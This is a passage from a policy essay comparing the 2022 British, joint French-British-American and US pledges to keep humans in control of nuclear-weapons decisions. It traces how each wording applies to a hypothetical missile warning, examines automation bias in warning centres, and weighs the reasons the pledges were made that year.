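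The promise to keep a human in the loop does not limit the decisions a president might make or give him more time to make them. A no-first-use policy would have ruled out some of those decisions, and a lower alert level might have given him more time.

### The fail-safe review

Two paragraphs after the promise, the department announced an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of American nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. Congress had ordered the review in its defence authorisation act for 2022, passed in December 2021.

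Supporters call such an exercise a fail-safe review. In a fail-safe system, a part can break down without causing a catastrophe. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces the term in nuclear planning to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Under that plan, bombers could take off on warning of an attack but would fly on to their targets only if they received a specific instruction, so if communications failed, they would not attack.

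The United States had held one earlier review of this kind, from 1990 to 1992, under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Her committee examined both halves of the always/never dilemma. Berghofer credits it with at least one change, the coded control devices that the US Navy added to the Trident missiles on its submarines in the late 1990s. British submarines still lack this safeguard.

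Former senator Sam Nunn, co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed in March 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct a fail-safe review, according to the European Leadership Network's *global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*. His organisation then pressed Congress to require one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the review aims to find ways to prevent unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons, including use caused by a false warning. Congress was mainly concerned about new cyber, space and information warfare threats.

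This review could have given the promise of human control an outside check, which it otherwise lacked. The reviewers were not part of the nuclear organisation but had access to classified information, so they could have examined whether people in the warning centres were able to question their computers' output. However, public descriptions of the reviewers' task do not mention the promise.

The US fail-safe review was finished in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that Congress was briefed, whereas Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not been. The Initiative is probably right, since it had worked with Congress on the mandate and Berghofer was inferring. She also found that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review or how it would act on the findings.

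### American reactions

The promise attracted almost no attention at first. The Department of Defense (2022) did not mention it in the release announcing the NPR, nor did the Federation of American Scientists in a long analysis. Young quoted other sentences from the same paragraph without mentioning it. Even Moniz and Nunn, who welcomed the NPR on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the fail-safe review rather than the promise.

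Noah Greene of the Center for a New American Security quoted the sentence in full in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (March 2023) and treated it as a commitment about AI. He called it "a valuable first step that other nuclear powers should follow" but thought it depended too much on circumstances. He argued that the United States felt no need for autonomous nuclear weapons partly because it did not see its rivals building them. He imagined a future in which Russia and China had deployed such weapons and the Pentagon dropped its promise in response.

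Greene proposed a treaty, led by the five permanent members of the Security Council, banning research on semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons that use AI. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a sentence in a policy review. But a ban on research would be even harder to verify than a ban on deployment, because much of the work would be software development that inspectors could not easily distinguish from permitted projects.

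An article in War on the Rocks is more favorable, saying that the department stated its position "formally and unequivocally" and that American openness about military AI could set an example. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to account.

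Other critics thought the main danger was the president. Tara Drozdenko (2022), also of the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted Biden to rule out starting a nuclear war and to end the president's sole authority to order a launch. Drozdenko argued in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat* that these changes would immediately lower the risk of a war begun through misunderstanding or error. Young warned of a launch ordered on faulty information or by "a president unhinged from reality".

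Keeping a human in the loop does not protect against that, because the human making the decision would be the same president. The usual argument for sole authority is that a second official whose consent was required might not be reachable in time. But the department had just written that the president would have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios and that the forces could survive a first strike. If so, there would usually be time to get a second person's consent.

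The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *The National Defense Strategy and Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) questioned whether that reassurance would last. It cited Rose Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state, who expected better sensors and data analysis to let states track mobile missiles and eventually submarines. Leaders who doubted their forces could survive would be more tempted to act on a false alarm. AI could then put pressure on the president without being part of American NC3.

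At the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 1 November, administration officials answered their critics, mostly on first use. Richard Johnson, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said that officials had spent many months consulting allies. Some allies were especially exposed to non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, he said, so the administration "couldn't move in that direction at this time". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official by then at a disarmament group, confirmed to Air & Space Forces Magazine (*US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy*) that allies had lobbied hard. He thought that their worries had outweighed the question of whether threatening first use was credible or necessary.

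Johnson also said that the bar for nuclear use would be very high and that only a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks could meet it, but the department deliberately gave no examples. The magazine's account of the event includes no defence of sole authority.

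## What each wording requires, step by step

On any ordinary reading, all three promises rule out a machine deciding by itself to start a nuclear war. They differ on who the human must be and how much of the work before and after the decision needs a human. The table compares the UK government's June strategy, the July paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the US Department of Defense's October review.

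| | Britain | Joint paper | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose control | "human political control" | "human control and involvement" | "a human 'in the loop'" |
| Over what | "our nuclear weapons" | Actions critical to "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Actions critical to "decisions by the President" on nuclear use |
| At which stages | "at all times", with no list of stages | "informing and executing" the decision | "informing and executing" the decision |
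| Mentions AI | Yes | No | No |
| Covers ending nuclear use | Not explicitly, but "at all times" would include it | Not explicitly, but decisions "concerning" nuclear use could include it | Yes, "initiate and terminate" |
| Asks other states to follow | Yes | No | No |

### What the terms mean

Britain had already used most of its wording in the *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021*, which says that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons and continues, "This ensures that political control is maintained at all times." In 2022 the Ministry of Defence added the word "human" and the clause about AI. The earlier passage suggests that by "political" control officials mean the prime minister's sole authority to order a launch. If so, Britain could keep its promise even if software did everything that led up to the order.

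A later answer in the House of Lords supports this narrow reading. In *Nuclear Weapons*, the defence minister Coaker (2025) was asked about AI in nuclear command. He replied that only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and repeated the 2022 promise. He would not discuss command arrangements in detail, but said research into the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way.

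"Sovereign decisions" in the joint paper concerns which country decides, not whether a person or a machine does. British ministers use "sovereign" in the same way. After Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, an MP asked whether this had weakened British independence. The minister Luke Pollard answered that both countries remained sovereign nuclear-weapon states that made their own decisions, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*.

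The word "sovereign" would allow a general with delegated authority to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Britain's "political" would not. The American promise covers only decisions "by the President", so it would not cover a commander's decision under delegated authority.

The word "informing" extends the joint and American promises furthest. A promise about authorisation alone, which the American commission had recommended, applies only when the leader gives the order. Informing the leader includes detecting an attack, judging whether it is real and preparing the options. Elsewhere in its review, the Department of Defense lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control. Three inform a decision: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, and holding the conference at which the leader decides. The other two are receiving and executing the president's orders,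 and managing and directing the forces. The department did not connect this list with its promise, but the list is the best available guide to what the promise covers.

The word "critical" narrows the promise again, and neither document defines the word. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments have yet to spell out fully which actions must stay in human hands. One reasonable test is whether a mistake in the action could change the leader's decision. Reporting an attack would count as critical under this test, because a false report could change the decision. Completing an official's sentences in a word processor, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives as an uncontroversial use of AI, normally would not count.

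Intelligence reports written with the help of a language model are harder to categorize, because they may reach the president's advisers only indirectly. Shanahan wants American leaders to require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in producing assessments that support nuclear options.

"Executing" covers what happens after the decision, and "terminate" extends this to stopping the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan writes that in American doctrine, directing the forces means implementing decisions on the "execution, termination, destruction, and disablement of nuclear weapons". The Department of Defense also wrote that if deterrence failed, the United States would try to end the conflict at the lowest possible level of damage. A president could hardly do that without a reliable way to halt a strike, so it makes sense to promise human involvement in stopping a strike as well as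 starting one.

In the joint paper, the three governments promised human "involvement" as well as "control". A leader who had only set a system's rules years earlier would not satisfy the requirement for involvement. But "involvement" alone is a weak term. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the work of the United Nations, objected that Britain's phrase for conventional weapons, "context appropriate human involvement", "could mean almost anything". Because the governments also promised control, having a person merely watch should not be enough.

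None of the three promises bars AI from any stage.

### One missile warning under the three promises

A hypothetical government has made all three promises and, like the United States, keeps the option of launch under attack. An infrared satellite detects heat from what look like four missiles.

In step 1, detection, the satellite and its computers work automatically, with nobody approving each reading. The joint and American promises must allow this, provided that a person checks the result before anyone acts on it. Sensors were already automatic when the joint paper called human control a long-standing policy, so the American sentence cannot mean that a person must authorise every measurement, even though detecting an attack is critical to informing the leader. Britain's promise requires nothing at this step, because the prime minister has no decision to make yet.

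Software then merges the satellite data with radar tracks and rates an attack as likely (step 2, assessment). Under the joint and American wordings, a person must check this rating before it reaches the leader. The popular phrase "in the loop" leaves it unclear whether early warning counts. The full American sentence suggests that it does, because it includes "informing", which would add little if the loop began with the president.

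Both wordings still let software do the merging and the rating. Neither specifies whether the officer who checks the result must see the original data, have other evidence or be free to overrule the computer. Britain's wording does not require an officer, and its clause about AI allows for software of this kind.

The software could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real launch as harmless. The sequence would then end at step 2, perhaps without anyone knowing there had been a decision to make. If dismissing a signal counts as an action critical to informing the leader, people would have to review what the software discards. Reviewing every harmless source of heat would be impractical, so a government would need a rule about which ones to check, and none of the promises includes one.

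In this case the duty team accepts the warning, and officers bring the leader into a conference (step 3). A language model has drafted the briefing, and planning software has ranked three possible responses (step 4). If the briefing and the ranking count as critical, the joint and American wordings require a person to be responsible for both. That person could read the draft aloud unchanged. None of the promises entitles the leader to know that a machine wrote the briefing, how confident the software was, or which options it left out.

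A separate American rule provides some protection at step 4. According to the Department of Defense, the defense secretary reviews and approves all nuclear plans, and lawyers check them against the law of war. Software that ranked existing plans would therefore be choosing among options people had already examined. The Nuclear Posture Review does not explain how these checks would work for a new strike planned during the crisis.

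At step 5, authorisation, the leader decides to fire. The promises are most alike at this step, since each implies that a human makes the choice. The joint and American sentences assume this, because they cover the actions that inform and execute a decision but do not mention the act of deciding. None of the promises requires the leader to understand the software, consult anyone or wait for a second sensor.

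Lowther and McGiffin's automatic "dead hand" would replace this step with a choice made in peacetime. It is hardest to reconcile with the American wording, because nobody would be in the loop when the software assessed whether an attack was under way or when it released the order. The word "involvement" in the joint wording excludes it almost as firmly. Britain's "at all times" also counts against it, but less clearly.

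A command centre now sends the order to the forces (step 6). Computers can encrypt the message and choose its route, but under the joint and American wordings a person should release it. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI will help orders arrive quickly and securely, but want humans "in or at least on the loop". Sending the order is surely critical to executing the decision, so having a person only on the loop would fall short of the American promise. Britain's wording requires only that the order be the prime minister's own, so software must not originate or alter it.

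Finally, crews authenticate the message and launch the missiles (step 7). It is unclear whether the joint and American promises require these crews. A government could install launchers that fire automatically on receiving a valid code, and argue that the leader was the human in the loop for everything that followed. However, the words "for all actions" suggest that the promises require a person at each critical stage. The promises cannot sensibly cover the missile's flight, when nobody can intervene.

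Suppose a radar finds no missiles a minute after the order goes out, and the leader wants to cancel. The American wording explicitly covers this decision. Software that detected the error could alert people but could not cancel the order by itself, because that would remove people from executing the president's original decision. The wording does not rule out an automatic lock that blocks a launch nobody has ordered, because the lock does not interfere with any presidential decision. The joint paper's reference to decisions "concerning" nuclear use is broad enough to cover a cancellation. Britain's wording requires the prime minister to remain in control after giving the order, but it does not guarantee that a cancellation would arrive in time.

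### When people defer to the machine

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* raises the main objection to all three promises. It describes a hypothetical chain, with no people in it, that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to the leader. It argues that this would technically keep a human in the loop or in political control, even though the leader would have no other information.

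The argument works against Britain's wording but overstates the weakness of the other two. They require a person to take part in informing the leader, and in this case nobody would have. A government could meet that requirement by adding one officer to approve each assessment, but if the officer always agreed with the software, the leader would be no better off.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the officer's independence matters. Suppose that one in every 10,000 suspicious sensor readings is a real attack, and that the software raises an alarm for 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of harmless readings. Every 10,000 readings would produce about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. If an equally accurate officer using separate evidence also concludes that an attack is under way, the probability rises to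 about 50 percent. If the officer merely repeats the software's result, the probability stays at about 1 percent, but the leader hears that a computer and a trained officer have both confirmed the attack.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examines how readily people change their minds after receiving advice. In May 2025 the researchers asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly obscured picture and answer. They then usually received advice, right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

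The cadets changed their answers after 14 percent of the recommendations, and the public after 23 percent. These figures combine good and bad advice from both sources, so they do not directly measure over-reliance on AI. They also understate how often people switched when the advice contradicted them, because they include advice that matched people's answers and gave them no reason to switch. About half the advice was right and half was wrong, so it would have contradicted people roughly half the time, however skilled they were. If people switched only when contradicted, the cadets switched in about 28 percent of disagreements and the public in about 46 percent.

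Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated and suggest that military education may help, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent, so they had more reason to trust their own answers. They also knew more about AI, partly because they took the test three years later.

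For nuclear decisions, the result is mildly encouraging about trained officers but less so about leaders. A president or prime minister may have had no comparable training, and none of the promises requires any. The test also differed from a real warning because most of the pictures contained enough information to identify the aircraft, so participants could check the advice against what they had seen, while a leader at the end of an automated chain would have nothing to check it against.

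More accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators would find it harder to doubt a mistaken warning system if it had been right for years.

Military accidents show that people can trust a computer too much or too little. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though it had human operators in the loop, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. The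 three promises require a human in cases like these but don't address how that person should weigh the computer's judgement.

Governments have gone into more detail about conventional weapons. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons in which states considered it necessary for people to have sufficient information about the system and the situation. The report also lists the ability to exercise judgement and to interrupt or switch off the system. Applied to step 2, that standard would give the duty officer a right to other evidence and the power to reject the software's rating. The joint paper's "control" could include both, but the paper does not commit its authors to either.

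Saltini and Pan argue in War on the Rocks that AI's limitations persist even when states keep human oversight. They call commitments without benchmarks and a system of governance "little more than an illusion of safety". This is an overstatement, because even the loosest of the three wordings is hard to reconcile with a dead hand. The criticism is more accurate for steps 2 to 4, where a government could keep the promises with very little human judgement.

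### How AI might help

Warning centre staff have to interpret a growing volume of sensor data, and AI could make their work more reliable. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) writes that AI could speed up the vetting of possible launches before officers inform the leader, and might help distinguish between types of attack. Higgins (2025) expects it to find patterns in sensor data faster than a person can.

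Suppose that better software cut the false alarm rate in the invented example above from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Every 10,000 readings would then produce about ten false alarms instead of 100, and the probability that an alarm was real would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent. A government that banned AI from assessment would forgo this large improvement. Most alarms would still be false, however, so the officer's separate evidence would matter as much as before.

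It is uncertain whether real systems would achieve this. In 1983, Soviet computers misled Stanislav Petrov's unit by mistaking sunlight and clouds for missiles, according to Chatham House. Modern software might recognise that pattern, particularly now that designers know about it, but the next false alarm may have a cause missing from the training data. Saltini warns that AI could also falsely detect missiles or miss real ones. She considers it most useful for narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight built in.

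Faster processing could also give decision-makers longer to respond, as Su and colleagues note. According to evidence submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, human control over use is not enough, because leaders also need accurate information and as much time as possible to decide. If software cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the leader could have three more minutes to question the warning. The government could instead launch sooner, and it would still be keeping its promise of human control as long as people remained involved.

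## Why the pledges came in 2022

In all three countries, the decision to launch had rested with the president or prime minister for decades, so the governments could have promised human control long before 2022. They gave no reason for the timing in their statements. Five explanations are plausible, and more than one can be true. The table shows the evidence one would expect to find if each were the main motive.

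| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI in nuclear command | Soon after the expert warnings of 2019–2021 | Names AI or automation | Rival militaries, specialists |
| A wish to look responsible beside Russia | After the invasion of 24 February 2022 | Praises responsible conduct, blames Russia | All NPT parties |
| Something to offer non-nuclear states | At the Review Conference, whenever it met | A commitment the Conference could adopt | Non-nuclear states |
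| An invitation to China and Russia | When talks among the five looked possible | Neutral, easy for others to copy | Beijing and Moscow |
| Low cost | Any time | "Maintain" or "continue" | Nobody in particular |

Four American officials discussed the promise or the joint paper between September 2022 and July 2024. No British or French official is known to have explained the timing afterwards.

### Two accidents of the calendar

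The pledges came in 2022 partly by chance. The Review Conference was due in May 2020, TASS reported, but the pandemic delayed it until August 2022. In May 2020 the American commission on AI had not reported, Donald Trump was president, Britain had no defence AI strategy, and the five nuclear-weapon states had not made the leaders' statement that the joint paper was meant to carry forward. France, Britain and the United States could still have promised human control, but they would have had to do so in a very different paper. A conference before late February 2022 would also have preceded the invasion of Ukraine.

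The American review was also late. According to Mount, the administration began it in July 2021 and intended to publish it in January 2022. If it had done so, and if the text had already contained the pledge, the United States would have made the pledge before the war and five months before Britain. The order of publication is therefore poor evidence of who had the idea first.

The commission had asked for a statement in the "next" Nuclear Posture Review, which was Biden's. New administrations usually write one early in their term. This largely explains the timing of the American pledge. The three pledges came within five months of each other partly because a postponed conference and a delayed review fell in the same half-year as a British strategy.

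### Worry about AI

Britain's promise fits this explanation best. The Ministry of Defence made it in a strategy about AI, in a sentence that mentions AI, and had just warned of escalation at machine speed.

The joint paper and the NPR fit this explanation less easily because neither mentions AI, even though the commission had supplied a sentence that explicitly ruled it out. But both cover actions "informing" a decision, which the commission had not requested, and AI is most likely to be used in the steps that inform a leader. A government worried only about disobedient officers would have had little reason to promise human involvement in assessing a warning. This is an inference from one word, however, and that word could have come from standard American descriptions of nuclear command's functions.

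Later statements by American officials are much more explicit. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official, told journalists that the United States had made a clear commitment with Britain and France: "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI" (US State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024). He was asked about AI and cyberattacks, wasn't sure the journalist meant nuclear weapons, and raised the commitment himself. The Japan Times (2024) reported his remark as a declaration that only humans, and never AI, would make such decisions.

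Dean's version is closer to the commission's recommendation than to the joint paper. He mentioned the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform and execute it.

In July 2024, his colleague Bell quoted the joint paper's promise without its opening words about long-standing policy, and called it a "clear red line with respect to the use of AI and automation" (*Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, 2024). By March 2025, outside researchers were reading it the same way. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists the joint paper first among efforts to govern AI in nuclear command.

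These accounts are weak evidence of what the drafters thought in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, and by 2024 governments wanted to have something to show on AI. Bell was speaking at an event about new technologies and had good reason to present an existing promise as relevant to them. But the promises came before ChatGPT's release, so the public alarm that followed it cannot have prompted them. If worry about AI was the motive, it was the older worry among specialists, which had grown out of the "dead hand" debate and the commission's work.

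The Arms Control Association (2023) claims that this worry reached the Pentagon through the commission, which adopted the association's advice and whose report then influenced the NPR. The association was describing its own achievements to supporters, and it cited no official or document for the influence on the NPR. The claim is still plausible, since the commission had asked for a statement in the NPR and something close to it appeared there.

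Any worry about AI was limited to a narrow set of uses. In the same remarks, Bell said that AI could make nuclear relations more stable, for instance by giving decision-makers high-quality information.

### A contrast with Russia

Adam Scheinman, who had led the American delegation in New York, gave the account closest in time to the joint paper. He spoke a few weeks after the Conference, at an event recorded in Chatham House's *Nuclear Proliferation in a Fragmenting World* (2022). He said that Russia and China were modernising their arsenals to change the balance of power in their regions, whereas the United States, Britain and France were mostly replacing what they had. The joint paper, he said, "was intended to point out these important distinctions". He objected to treating all five nuclear-weapon states as "equal in sin".

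American leaders had presented the paper in the same spirit on the opening day. In *President Biden Statement Ahead of the 10th Review Conference*, Biden (2022) promised that the United States would be "a responsible steward of its nuclear arsenal". In *Secretary Antony J. Blinken's Remarks to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*, Blinken (2022) attacked Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats and Russia's use of the Zaporizhzhia power plant as a military base. Blinken then described American restraint, saying that the United States had called off scheduled tests of long-range missiles and had not raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. He introduced the joint paper only after this, as a set of practices to expect of "every responsible NPT nuclear weapon state".

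The contrast with Russia explains the joint paper well, but it explains the sentence on human control less well. Blinken's example from the paper was the effort to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used again. The Russian president's deliberate threats alarmed other governments in 2022, and nobody doubted that a human was in control of those. If the three states had wanted to embarrass Moscow over automation, they could have mentioned Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteed retaliation, but they did not. It seems more likely that they were listing practices they could honestly claim, including human control.

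Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an even weaker explanation for the British and American documents. Britain had already written in 2021 that political control of its weapons "is maintained at all times". The United States sent its classified review to Congress less than five weeks after the invasion, and had begun work on it the previous summer.

### "Responsible" nuclear powers

The joint paper's language developed partly in Britain. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, has run a programme on nuclear responsibilities with a research institute at the University of Birmingham since 2016. The programme has covered Britain, India, Pakistan and several non-nuclear states, including Japan and Brazil.

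*The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* (Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues, 2024), written for BASIC, sorts what governments say about responsibility at NPT meetings into four kinds of statement. A government may blame someone for an event, describe a duty, claim to be a responsible state, or say that it does something responsibly. BASIC encourages governments to discuss duties and conduct, but discourages the label "responsible nuclear weapon state", which it considers polarising. It says its work has steered Britain away from using the label.

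The joint paper partly fits that advice. Its title uses the phrase "responsible practices", which describes conduct, and the three governments did not call themselves responsible nuclear-weapon states. But they described a duty to be "responsible custodians" and, in the same paragraph, accused Russia of "irresponsible" rhetoric. Blinken's phrase in New York was almost exactly the label BASIC had warned against.

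There is no public evidence that British officials brought this vocabulary of responsibility to the joint draft, though they may have. Others had used it too. Scholars were writing about India as a "responsible" nuclear power in 2007, and China called itself "a responsible state" at an NPT meeting in 2019.

Accusations of irresponsibility have become a regular part of NPT diplomacy. In *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT*, Dee (2025) counted 330 uses of "responsible" and related words at a preparatory meeting in spring 2025. Britain called Russia an "irresponsible nuclear weapons state", while France described itself as a responsible one. Russia replied that its warnings to the West were "fully in line with the logic of deterrence".

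Russia was right that France, Britain and the United States also rely on the threat of nuclear use. They respond by distinguishing defensive threats from coercive ones, a distinction many non-nuclear states had rejected in New York.

A more basic objection is that talk of responsibility helps governments keep their weapons. *No such thing as 'nuclear responsible'* (2022), a University of Auckland commentary published four days after the Conference ended, argues that such language makes nuclear-armed states seem less violent and makes it more acceptable for them to keep and modernise their arsenals. According to Spilman and colleagues, Brazilian officials have called responsible possession an oxymoron. A promise of human control is open to this criticism because it presents the people who could start a nuclear war as trustworthy.

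BASIC's researchers reply that claiming to be responsible is different from having responsibilities. Dee proposes that governments drop the claim and discuss what they owe one another. Spilman and colleagues argue that, with few binding arms control agreements left, shared ideas about duties could help to restrain nuclear states and reduce risk. Non-nuclear states use the same vocabulary when they speak of the nuclear powers' "special responsibilities" to disarm, so they would give up an argument for disarmament by abandoning it.

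This is a good defence of talking about duties, provided that somebody checks whether governments carry them out. It is a weaker defence of the joint paper, which combined duties with self-praise and blame. Some diplomats have lost patience with the vocabulary. One told Dee in 2024 that nuclear responsibilities were "our greatest bugbear" and that the words only deepened division. The British government is evidently still interested, since its foreign ministry hosted the September 2025 workshop for which Dee wrote the paper.

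### Something for the non-nuclear states

Non-nuclear states came to the 2022 review conference in New York with a long list of unmet demands. *10th NPT Review Conference* (2022), a briefing by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), put the number of remaining weapons at nearly 13,000. Governments had not carried out several steps agreed at past conferences, including ratifying the test-ban treaty, negotiating an end to the production of fissile material, and further American and Russian reductions. Spilman and colleagues found that non-nuclear states also stressed the special responsibility of the nuclear powers to reduce risks, whereas governments at the 2015 conference had mostly talked about responsibilities shared by everyone. They attribute the change mainly to worsening security and frustration over disarmament.

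Governments that were refusing larger steps therefore had a reason to offer smaller ones, which make up most of the joint paper. At the Chatham House event, Patricia Lewis, the institute's research director for international security, summed up the nuclear powers' usual defence as "we've done more than you think", and much of the joint paper fits that description.

But governments normally publicise what they have to offer, and neither Blinken's remarks to the Conference nor the ministers' joint statement mentioned human control. Blinken spoke instead about secure communication channels, talks on fissile material, and a new programme with Britain on peaceful nuclear energy. The three governments also had not put the promise in a form that the Conference could adopt.

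Scheinman said the American delegation was surprised to find consensus within reach, because it had thought Russia's war made agreement unlikely. If the delegation expected no final document, it had less reason to prepare concessions for one and more reason to put its own record on paper. This is an inference about motives, but it would explain both the wording and the lack of publicity.

This explanation barely applies to the other two texts. The British strategy mainly addressed the armed forces and industry. In the NPR, the Pentagon refused larger steps, such as declaring that the sole purpose of the US arsenal was to deter nuclear attack, but it did not present human control as compensation. The US Department of Defense's *Deterrence Alone Will Not Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, a factsheet issued with the NPR, begins its case for arms control with the extension of New START.

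### An invitation to China and Russia

Britain was the only one of the three countries to use its statement to ask other nuclear states to make the same promise. The commission had wanted the United States to make that request.

In any case, the joint paper was poorly suited to inviting Russia and China to join. The three governments condemned Russia in its opening paragraph and, by Scheinman's account, meant the whole document to set them apart from Russia and China. Relations at the Conference in New York were poor. On the fifth day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, attacked American nuclear policy in a speech that his government published as *The Chinese Representative Severely Denounces the United States' Passive Policy Measures* (2022). Blinken's remark about what to expect of every responsible nuclear-weapon state implied that Russia and China should meet the same standard,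 but he was holding them to it more than asking them to join.

The invitation is much clearer in 2023. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, a speech given on 2 June, Sullivan (2023) proposed new measures for the five nuclear-weapon states that hold regular talks known as the P5 process. He wanted them to begin by notifying one another of missile launches, which might build momentum for four further measures. The first he named was "maintaining a 'human-in-the-loop'" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. The others were crisis communications, openness about nuclear policy, and rules for non-nuclear weapons that could affect deterrence.

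The press made this sound more ambitious. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human. Sullivan had spoken only of areas where the five "could take further steps". He did not mention AI in that passage, though later in the speech he said it made nuclear risks more complex.

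In May 2024 Dean said that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", preferably within the P5. Two months later Bell said that the United States had encouraged both governments to make the same commitment, and that the P5 had not reached consensus on Sullivan's proposals. In the same speech she praised the joint paper for recording responsible actions "in striking contrast to the other Nuclear Weapons States". It is difficult to persuade rivals to endorse a document that is also used to show that they behave badly.

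By 2023, American officials were thus using the promise to encourage other states to make the same one, but there is little public evidence that they made it for that reason. Bell did not say when the encouragement began, so they may have approached other states privately in 2022.

### A promise that cost little

The wording of the statements is what one would expect if the promise was easy to make. All three governments promised to maintain human control. Britain would ensure that political control "is maintained", and the joint paper and the NPR both say "will maintain". The joint paper also calls human control "long-standing policy", and Bell said that the three governments had "reaffirmed" a commitment. NSCAI had already described the norm as "widely accepted in the United States".

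The politics of the NPR support the same explanation. Mount describes a bitter struggle over the review, in which Republicans and some officials worked to stop Biden from narrowing the role of nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon removed Leonor Tomero, the official in charge. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, said that the review should provide "validation, that we like the strategy we have". Mount's account of these disputes does not mention human control. A sentence confirming existing practice would have suited Richard and gave Biden's supporters no reason to object.

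Nor did the promise prevent any of the three from buying AI for any part of the nuclear chain.

The governments gave up little by making the promise, which explains why it met so little resistance and attracted so little notice. This doesn't explain the date, because they would have given up just as little in 2015. It is also less clear that they gave up little by including the word "informing", because they had published almost nothing about who must assess a warning.

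Russia and China did not make the pledge in 2022, even though it would have required little of them. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-weapon states, finds that all five accept the idea of a human in the loop, though perhaps not in the same sense, and that all five value AI for early detection and decision support. Yet Bell could report no agreement in July 2024. Accepting the principle was evidently not enough when the proposal came from a rival, or when the five might have had to define "human in the loop".

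### Different motives in London, Paris and Washington

Britain's June 2022 text is the only government document that includes both worry about AI and the wish to bring in other states. The promise was also easy for Britain to make, since most of the wording was ready from 2021. The war mattered more to Britain's part in the joint paper than to its own promise.

French officials, by contrast, treated AI in nuclear command as a "non-subject", and nothing they published before July 2022 suggests that they wanted to make a promise about it. They could accept a sentence that left out AI and described human control as existing policy without changing their doctrine or their habit of silence. France therefore most likely agreed because the statement drew a contrast with Russia and required little of it, though this inference rests on the absence of other evidence. The drafters may have omitted AI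 to suit France. If so, that was not the only reason, because the United States omitted it again in a document that needed no French approval.

The United States probably had different reasons for its two texts. The most likely source of the idea is specialists' worry about AI, which the commission passed on, and the regular posture review gave officials a place to state it. Scheinman said directly that the purpose of the joint paper was to distinguish the three countries from Russia and China. The classified review of March 2022 would help to test this account. If it already contained the promise, officials had probably settled on it before the war or in the war's first weeks, and the joint paper gave them an early chance to publish it.

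## What became of the pledges, 2023–2026

American officials put the joint paper's sentence on human control into an international declaration in February 2023 but removed it by November. About sixty governments endorsed the same sentence at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The United States, Britain and France repeated it at the United Nations in October 2025 when explaining why they had opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command. In 2026 the Trump administration renewed the separate American promise in slightly different words.

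### A clause that lasted nine months

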